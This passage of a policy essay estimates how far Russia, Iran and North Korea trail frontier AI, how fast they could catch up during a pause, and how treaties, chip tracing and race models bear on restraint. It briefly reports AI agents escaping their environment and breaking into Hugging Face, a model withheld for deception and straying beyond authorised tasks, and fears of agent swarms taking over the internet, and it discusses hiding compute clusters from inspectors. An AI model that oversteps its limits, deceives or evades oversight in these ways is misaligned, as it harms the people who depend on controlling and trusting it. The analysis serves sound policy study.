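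The rest of the known work covers faces, voices, tracking moving objects and simulated battles. A lag behind GPT-5 matters little for these programs, since a drone doesn't need to be able to write software to recognise a tank.

The formula's estimate that North Korea is about four years behind is too low. It counts 1,600 gaming cards as equal to 100 H100s, though the cards have little memory and slow connections. If they ran at 10% of peak speed instead of 35%, 100 days of training would use about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Modern methods would make the resulting model better than GPT-3 in some ways, but a model that small can't store as many facts. There is no evidence that anyone in North Korea has attempted such a run, so any figure for its training lag would be a guess.

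### Access and running capacity

The access lag is almost the same for all three states because they can download the same open-weight models. Raschka's latest figure for the best of these models was 93 days, but the gap is usually larger on tests with private questions. A safer estimate is three to eight months, with five as the central figure.

North Korea is the exception if it has only its known hardware, because its gaming cards are too slow for a model like K3. The small models that suit those cards are probably one to two years behind on exam-style questions and further behind on long tasks. A few dozen smuggled or rented data-centre chips would reduce the lag to about five months.

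Sber released GigaChat 4 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, so Iran and North Korea can download it too. They have little reason to while better Chinese models are available, but it would be a useful fallback if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing theirs. GigaChat 4 also needs fewer chips to run than K3. Sber recommends two servers with eight H100s each, according to Antipov, so 10,000 chips could run about 600 copies, compared with 180 of K3. A Russian ministry with many users may therefore reasonably choose GigaChat 4, even though it is the weaker model.

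The table shows how many copies of K3 each country could run if it used all its chips for this, at a comfortable 56 H100s per copy. Russia's range reflects its uncertain stock of 3,000 to 40,000 H100e. Iran's range is based on a prewar stock of 300 to 3,000 H100e.

| State | Training lag | Access lag | Running capacity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, for comparison | 5 months (3 to 8) | 5 months (3 to 8) | About 50,000 copies | Fairly high for the lags, moderate for capacity |
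| Russia | 16 months (12 to 24) | 5 months (3 to 8) | 180 copies (50 to 700) | Moderate for the lags, low for capacity |
| Iran | Not measurable; probably 3 years or more | 5 months (3 to 8) if it still has a few dozen good chips | About 18 copies before the war (5 to 50); unknown now | Low |
| North Korea | Not measurable | 1 to 2 years on known gaming cards; about 5 months with data-centre chips | None at a useful speed on known cards | Very low |

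## How fast others would catch up if the leaders stopped

Russia's best model is about 16 months behind the American frontier, but Russia would need more than 16 months to catch up if the American companies stopped today. The leaders made that progress by increasing their training compute about fivefold each year and improving their methods about threefold. Russian developers would have far fewer new chips.

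### Why an old capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a follower gains capability every year even if its stock of chips stays the same. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that.

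Their model has two steps. Money buys a number of operations, and the operations produce a certain performance. Chips give more operations per dollar each year, and better methods give more performance per operation. Pilz and colleagues separate two results:

- **The access effect:** a given performance costs less, so more developers can afford it.
- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

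Suppose three developers want a new capability, such as finding flaws in software. The one with the largest budget gets it first. Further improvements make it affordable for a mid-sized company and eventually for an individual, but by then the first developer has moved far beyond it. Leaders therefore usually keep their lead while their old capabilities spread.

The exception is a task on which performance can hardly improve any more. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little, and everyone else has caught up. By halting, the leaders would set a similar ceiling for themselves, giving up the performance effect while the access effect continued for everyone else. The leaders could still run many more copies of their models than a follower could.

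### From a lag to a catch-up time

Let F be the compute in a frontier training run when the leaders stop, and S the compute in the largest run a state can manage that day. Each year better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor a, and the state's own compute grows by a factor h. After t years, the state's run achieves as much as S × (a × h)^t operations would have achieved at the start. Setting this equal to F gives:

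time to catch up = ln(F ÷ S) ÷ (ln a + ln h)

For a state with a 100-fold shortfall, the answer depends heavily on what keeps improving:

| Yearly improvement | Calculation | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Methods 3× | 4.605 ÷ 1.099 | 4.2 |
| Methods 3×, state's compute 2× | 4.605 ÷ (1.099 + 0.693) | 2.6 |
| State's compute 2× only | 4.605 ÷ 0.693 | 6.6 |

The same 100-fold shortfall meant a lag of only 1.7 years, because the lag formula uses the leaders' fivefold annual growth in compute, while the catch-up formula uses the state's own, much slower growth. Catching up takes about 2.5 times the measured lag if the state gets no new chips, or about 1.5 times if its compute doubles every year. Both multipliers assume that methods keep improving threefold a year.

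| State | Starting point | No new chips | Compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Lag of 5 months (3 to 8) | 12 months (7 to 20) | 8 months (5 to 12) |
| Russia | Lag of 16 months (12 to 24) | 3.3 years (2.5 to 4.9) | 2 years (1.5 to 3) |
| Iran | 1,000 H100e before the war | 5.7 years (4.6 to 6.7) | 3.5 years (2.8 to 4.1) |
| North Korea | 100 H100e | 7.8 years (6.7 to 8.8) | 4.8 years (4.1 to 5.4) |

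The rows for Iran and North Korea compare their chips with the 165,000 to 1.65 million H100s that a 100-day frontier training run probably takes today. North Korea's catch-up times are too short because its gaming cards train large models very inefficiently.

The Chinese figures are close to scaling01's July forecast of 11 months for China's best models to match Claude Mythos Preview.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. This estimate is probably too short, because six months is close to that company's existing lag. They expect the next developer would catch up in "a couple of years" if the United States and China both stopped. That agrees with the faster Russian case, although the next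 developer might well be a French or South Korean company that can buy Nvidia chips legally.

Russia would struggle to achieve the faster case. Two doublings would take it from about 10,000 H100e to 40,000, and the extra 30,000 would cost about $1.5 billion at smugglers' prices. In the Indian shipment of 2024, 8,000 chips arrived in five months, but the second doubling alone would need 20,000, at a time when Chinese buyers are also short of chips.

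Faster progress in methods would make chips matter less. If methods improved tenfold a year, a 16-month lag would take about 2.3 years to close without any new chips, and 1.7 years if Russia's compute doubled.

### Weights, leaks and a slower field

The formula applies only to a state that trains its own model. Pilz and colleagues point out that a state can avoid the cost of training by using released weights or espionage.

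If only the American companies stopped, Chinese laboratories would probably match them in 8 to 12 months and might release the resulting model openly. If they did, Russia, Iran and North Korea could download a model that matches the American ones years before they could train one themselves. If Chinese companies stopped too, the three states would be left with the models they already have, which are about five months behind.

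Stealing a model would also be more valuable during a halt. A stolen model normally loses its advantage when an equally good open-weight model appears, but if the whole field stopped advancing, it could stay among the best for years.

A halt might also slow the followers. Much of what they know comes from the leaders, who can afford the largest teams and tend to find new methods first. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Since then, methods have spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and people changing jobs. If the leaders stopped, followers would have no new models to distil and no new demonstrations that an idea works at scale.

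If methods became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the state with the 100-fold shortfall would need 11 years to catch up without new chips, or 4.2 years if its compute doubled annually. Nobody knows how much progress would slow, and that uncertainty affects the estimate more than any uncertainty about Russia's chips.

A single discovery can also change the estimate. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. If a follower found or stole an idea that good, the estimate would fall from 4.2 years to 2.4. The leaders may already have unpublished methods like this, and engineers who no longer had models to train might take them elsewhere.

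How fast others catch up depends on what the leaders stop doing. If the leaders stop training larger models but keep publishing research, others can use that research to catch up with fewer resources, but they have to make their own progress if the leaders stop research too.

### What the proposed treaties would ban

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty restricts research as well as training. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on a council where each has a veto. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only approved methods. Because anyone can download existing models, the draft also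 limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set limits on training. These four are the MIRI draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a "pause button", Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The third column of the table shows how many H100s would be needed to reach each ban's threshold in 100 days at 35% of peak speed.

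| Proposal | Training banned above | H100s needed | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 330 | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 | Not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 330,000 | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 330,000 | 10^25 FLOP |

Treaty proposals generally set lower compute thresholds than existing laws, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, 1,000 times the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's proposed treaty.

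Three Sber models have already exceeded MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP: GigaChat 3.1, 3.5 and 4, the last of which took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. T-Bank's adaptation of a Chinese model probably exceeded the lower limit for existing models. If Iran's prewar stock was 1,000 H100s in one cluster, it could have passed 10^24 FLOP in about 33 days. If North Korea has 1,600 gaming cards and could link them, it would need about 11 months at 35% of peak speed, or about three years at 10%, which is more likely given the cards' slow connections.

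If the limit were 10^27 FLOP instead, Russia's 10,000 H100e would need nine years to reach it, so none of the three states could break the ban soon. But a state could build a much stronger model under that limit, and better methods would make the permitted models stronger each year.

MIRI's draft would also give owners 120 days to register any group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s and to move it to a site that inspectors can visit. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving the chips again. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so few private individuals would be affected.

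The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1,560 gigabytes, so any set of AI chips that held the whole model would have to be declared. A copy of GigaChat 4 runs on exactly 16 H100s, which would narrowly avoid having to be declared. North Korea's RTX 2070 cards would reach the memory limit first, at 160 cards, because matching the speed of 16 H100s takes about 256.

Even these limits would weaken without the restrictions on research. If methods kept improving threefold a year, in less than three years 16 unregistered H100s could train a model as good as those that now take 330. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to restrict research, though they admit such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

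The draft is least convincing about states that refuse to join. Its penalties begin with export controls and sanctions, which Russia, Iran and North Korea already face. After that, the coalition could take unspecified steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" those states' AI work. The draft uses the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, but North Korea left that treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Scher and colleagues expect that American and Chinese influence would bring almost every state in. China would have the most influence over North Korea, because most of North Korea's trade goes through China.

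### How large a secret project could be

An inspector can only monitor chips that someone has declared or found. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the limits fall, because smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings:

| Size | Power | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building |
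| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | None; it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample. The four it missed used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

Electricity records are less useful on their own. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A state could also generate the power itself. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

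These results are for data centres that nobody has tried to hide. If a government tried, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the larger size would be difficult. Company records identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e, and many of the rest are probably traceable. That leaves roughly a million unaccounted for, which is an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may detect more. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, about two years before the plant began operating.

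If Russia put all its estimated chips in one building, the site would be close to the smallest that satellites reliably find. A site holding all of Iran's or North Korea's chips would be well below that size. Stocks this small are easy to hide, but training anything near today's frontier on them would take many years.

If better methods cut the compute needed for a training run threefold each year, a run that takes 165,000 to 1.65 million H100s today will need fewer than 10,000 after 2.6 to 4.6 years. A state with a cluster the size of Russia's could then repeat the run in a building that satellites might miss.

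### The last one and a half percent

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly and inspect each other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who helped write parts of the plan, reports that the two countries could trace 98.5% of all chips. The untraced 1.5% of today's total would be about 300,000 H100 equivalents, or 30 times Russia's stock.

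The forecasters calculate that if China hid that much, it would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The catch-up formula gives a shorter time. A project with 1.5% of the leaders' compute, a 67-fold shortfall, would catch up in 3.8 years if methods improved threefold a year. Catching up would take a decade or more only if methods improved by about 1.5 times a year or less. The comparison is rough, because a decisive advantage is a higher bar than matching a frozen frontier, but it suggests that the forecasters' estimate depends on keeping new methods from reaching the hidden project.

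Past smuggling also makes 1.5% look optimistic. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is equivalent to 1.4 to 8% of the world total, though under Plan A the Chinese government would have agreed to help find those chips. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan needs declarations for about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, using inspection systems that mostly don't exist yet. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also want something in return for their cooperation.

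Ordinary computers are a smaller worry for now. The largest training run on chips in different places reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale and still used AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could link together in secret. But if training methods keep improving threefold a year, a scattered run as large as the biggest so far would match today's frontier in a little over six years.

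## Whether the leaders' restraint can hold

The usual argument against slowing down is that a less careful rival would go ahead anyway. Opponents of American AI safety laws say that China will jump ahead if the United States slows down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that "absolutely correct" in an interview with ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

The argument against the leaders slowing down depends on three claims: that a rival would carry on, that it would overtake the leaders before they sped up again, and that this would leave the world worse off than if they had never slowed. How plausible these claims are depends on the rival.

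### Which rivals could overtake the leaders

If the leaders paused, Russia would almost certainly keep developing AI, but it would need two to three years to catch up with them. Iran and North Korea would need longer.

Most proposals are for slowing down rather than stopping, which would use up the lead more gradually. At the growth rates used in the catch-up estimates, the leaders' training runs grow fivefold a year and their methods improve threefold, which together are equivalent to a 15-fold annual increase in computing power. At half speed, the increase would be √15, or about 3.9-fold. A country with no new chips gains only threefold a year from better methods, so it would still fall further behind.

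| Rival | Lag now | Yearly gain | Time to catch leaders moving at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, no new chips | 16 months | 3× | Never |
| Russia, compute doubling yearly | 16 months | 6× | 8 years |
| China, compute doubling yearly | 5 months | 6× | 2.6 years |
| China, improving as fast as the leaders do now | 5 months | 15× | 10 months |

China's lag has stayed fairly steady, so its recent pace has been close to the one in the last row. But part of that pace came from copying the leaders' models and methods, so China would probably slow down if the leaders did.

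China is therefore the only state that could overtake the leaders during a slowdown of a year or two. There is little sign that it would slow down too. Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as far as he knew, American officials who raised AI safety with China had met little interest. Relations have improved slightly since then. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). DeepSeek's December policy could lead the company to withhold some weights, but it does not limit what the company trains.

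An American company's closest rivals are other American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are often only weeks apart, so if one of them stopped alone, the others would pass it almost immediately. But losing the lead to another American company does much less harm than losing it to China, unless the new leader is much less careful. Competition among American companies is also the easiest case to fix, because Congress can bind them all with one law, as Amodei pointed out, while no law binds both the United States and China.

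### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition reduces safety. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

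A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. To win, the follower has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, so racing is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore races if

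s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ ÷ e

The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to Δ ÷ e, where Δ is the gap and e is the enmity. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. The follower could win only by choosing a safety level below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the follower, so it has nothing to gain by racing. The leader wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. At the same enmity, that chance could fall to zero with a gap of 0.6 and would rise to 83% with a gap of 0.1.

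Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas with an enmity of 0.6. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first two columns and between 0 and 2 in the last, so skill matters more in the last column and cutting corners matters less.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Two teams, skill matters more |
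|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| Only its own | 58% | 75% | 21% |
| Everyone's | 48% | 72% | 27% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in the first two columns, mainly because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability. But when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. The risk is always lowest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close.

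Frontier AI probably fits the last column better than the others. Chips and skilled staff take years to build up, while skipping a round of safety tests saves weeks or months. But the leading American companies have similar resources, so the gaps between them are small.

When everyone's capability is known, only the gap between the top two teams affects how much safety the leader chooses. A Russian laboratory 16 months behind doesn't affect that choice, which depends on the nearest American company and, after that, on China.

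The model is a simplification with one finish line, where the losers get nothing and do no harm. Real companies sell a series of AI models and can change their minds between releases. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for staying ahead of China, also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

### When a laggard gambles

In the two-team example, the follower gives up because the leader has already cut its own safety far enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state that is behind would take the risk instead of giving up. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. At each stage, a state can use what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

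If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners, because that is its only chance of winning.

A one-round version of their model shows why. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1. Assume that the leader is sure to win safely unless the laggard gambles, and that the gamble wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Gambling then pays if

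d ÷ w < e ÷ (1 − e)

With a 10% chance of disaster and a 20% chance of winning, the ratio of disaster risk to chance of winning is 0.5, and the laggard gambles at any enmity above about 0.33. If its chance of winning is only 2% and the risk of disaster is the same, the ratio is 5, and it gambles only if enmity is above about 0.83.

Iran and North Korea are very hostile to the United States but have almost no chance of winning a race to build frontier AI, and Russia has only a very small one. China is the one laggard with a real chance, so its view of what an American victory would mean matters most.

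This model and Armstrong's differ on whether a bigger gap is safer. In Armstrong's, a bigger gap always lets the leader be more careful. Stafford and colleagues find that when hostility is high and the laggard is capable, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. Export controls that hold China five months behind could therefore leave it in the most dangerous position, where it still hopes to win but is far enough behind to be tempted to gamble. Controls that held it three years behind would avoid this. Nobody has tested either model against a real AI race, so it would be unwise to base a policy on one alone.

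Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can backfire if it persuades states to use a more powerful version that they would otherwise have avoided. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Such copying is probably still a good idea, but it may reduce the danger less than expected.

### Do chip controls buy time for safety?

Amodei thinks the leaders can show restraint if they are far enough ahead. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States had a two-year lead, it might use six months of it to make its models safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, he said, American companies would have to worry both that China's AI is unsafe and that China will use it to dominate them. Speeding up to stay ahead leaves a country less time for care, while holding its rival back does not. Amodei admitted that the plan "may be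 futile".

The United States hasn't had a two-year lead in frontier AI, at least not recently. When the controls began in October 2022, some experts put it three years or more ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). By July 2026, some people in Washington thought the lead had shrunk to weeks. About five months is a better estimate. If Chinese companies kept their recent pace, a six-month halt by US companies would erase most or all of that lead, and six months at half speed would shorten it by about three months.

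Anthropic blames the small lead on smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation, and thinks that closing these loopholes could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese executives say that a lack of chips holds them back, and the lead might have been even smaller without the controls. But the measured lead has averaged seven months since 2023 and has never exceeded 14, so a lead as large as Anthropic describes would be a big change. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls that weaken its Chinese competitors.

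Other critics object that the controls make the race worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI became concern about China in particular, and then a policy of slowing China down. A Fortune commentary, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, accuses Amodei of promoting safety at home while stoking an arms-race narrative abroad.

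The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* can combine these two views. The leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity, so controls help if they widen the gap by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4. If controls widen the gap to 0.3 and raise enmity to 0.6, safety improves to 0.5. If they widen the gap by the same amount but raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.375.

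Nobody can measure hostility between the United States and China well enough to say how much of it the export controls caused. China was trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 controls, which suggests that much of the rivalry would exist without them. But the controls seem to have narrowed what the two governments can agree on, since Beijing would probably want them lifted in return for any serious limit on its own AI.

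This objection has little force for Russia, Iran and North Korea. They are under sanctions because of a war, nuclear weapons and missiles, and lifting the AI chip controls alone would hardly make their governments friendlier.

The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes the premise that an authoritarian country with advanced AI threatens others. It points out that Amodei himself expects China's own people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression. The objection is fair, since "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its citizens. But Russia has invaded its neighbour and North Korea steals from foreign companies, so the case that they threaten others doesn't depend on that word.

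### Cooperation and sabotage

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, a state that saw itself losing would have a strong reason to attack before its rival finished. The race would also leave little time to make sure the winner could control its system, and a winner that did control it would hold enough power to threaten its own democracy. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China would both prefer to hold back if each could be sure the other was doing the same.

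This is a strong argument against a race between governments that believe in superintelligence. It is weaker if a government expects AI to be very useful but not superintelligent, because that government would see no decisive advantage to win and no reason to attack first, and ordinary commercial competition would continue. Restraint also requires a way to check that the other side has stopped, and inspectors might miss a secret project with 10,000 or more H100s.

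In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from similar assumptions. They expect a state that sees a rival close to dominance to sabotage the rival's project, first with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the threat would deter any country from trying to win outright.

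Sabotage costs much less than a frontier model, so it suits a state that cannot catch up. Russia's hackers could plausibly disrupt an American training run, and Iran or North Korea might manage it against a badly protected company. Countries at war already attack computing sites. Drones struck Russian data centres in October, and an airstrike destroyed the computing centre at Sharif University in April. Those attacks were part of existing wars, but bombing a data centre in Texas would start a new one.

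The threat of sabotage also works only if rivals can see how far along a project is. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre but not a better training method, and a sudden advance could come before anyone had decided to act. Outside inspectors would help, because a state that could verify the leaders had slowed down would have less reason to sabotage them.

A bargain is also possible. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study agreements in which a lagging state gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up the bomb. When the rewards for being first are high, such a deal works only if the gap between the leader and the lagging state is neither too large nor too small. China might be in that range. Russia, Iran and North Korea most need chips, which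 the United States is unlikely to offer while the disputes behind the sanctions continue.

### What the companies have promised

Several companies' safety policies take into account that a competitor may be less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained a similar clause. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind's framework makes adopting its measures partly dependent on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

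These clauses make sense for each company separately, because if a dangerous ability is already available to everyone, one more model with it adds little risk. But when every company has such a clause, a single careless release can loosen the rules for all of them. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar ratchet, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others.

Models from Russia, Iran and North Korea can't reasonably trigger such a clause, since none of them is near the frontier. An open Chinese model could, and so could a model from a careless American developer.

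### What they have done

The companies have sometimes held back without any agreement. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

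In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

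OpenAI withheld a model in the middle of intense competition and was still among the leaders afterwards, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the futility argument. But it wasn't a very hard test. Customers don't want a model that deceives them, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. The delay before the next release was also short, and the company kept training other models. A harder test would be withholding a model that worked well and would have sold well but was too dangerous to release. Anthropic's decision in April to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations comes closer, but the public got a model of similar ability about two months later.

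Companies have committed to less in formal agreements. In September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". None of these terms would slow AI development.

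Two weeks earlier Amodei had proposed more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each company gives outside experts the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
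- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes agreements between competitors difficult.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In November he added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

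Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to go public, so a slowdown on its own terms would suit it. This is a good reason for lawmakers to set the limits, and Amodei's later outline moves in that direction. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg seems less interested. He argues that the defining question is who gets to use superintelligence, and Meta has not voluntarily submitted its models for evaluation, according to SmarterX.

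### Agreeing on a number

On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety grows. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two men would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future, and want every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

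Such limits need a number that rivals can compare. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. To calculate it, a laboratory takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Each laboratory would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

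Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with perplexity as a limit. Perplexity ignores the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining, so it misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push laboratories to shift effort to reinforcement learning.

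Kaplan's objections are convincing. Two models with the same loss can differ greatly after later training, and a company close to the limit could report results on text that its model predicts badly. A workable limit would probably need to combine several measures, and outside evaluators would have to run the tests.

Publishing such figures also carries a risk. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a race is more dangerous when every team knows everyone's capability than when no team knows any, but it can be safer than when each team knows only its own, especially when enmity is low. The leading companies already know their own figures and can test each other's released models. Sharing more is probably worthwhile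 if it makes an agreement possible, but could be harmful if the companies only learn how close they are to each other.

Two competitors published closely guarded figures within two weeks of each other, which is more openness than the futility argument would lead one to expect. But neither company has yet accepted a limit that would require it to give anything up, and no Chinese company has joined them. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

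### Being overtaken and being harmed

A state can do a lot of damage with AI without catching up to the leaders. North Korean hackers can search stolen files with a small model, and Russia can run a few hundred copies of Kimi K3, which has broken into a simulated company network without help. Russia will still be able to do this if it stays 16 months behind in training for the next decade.

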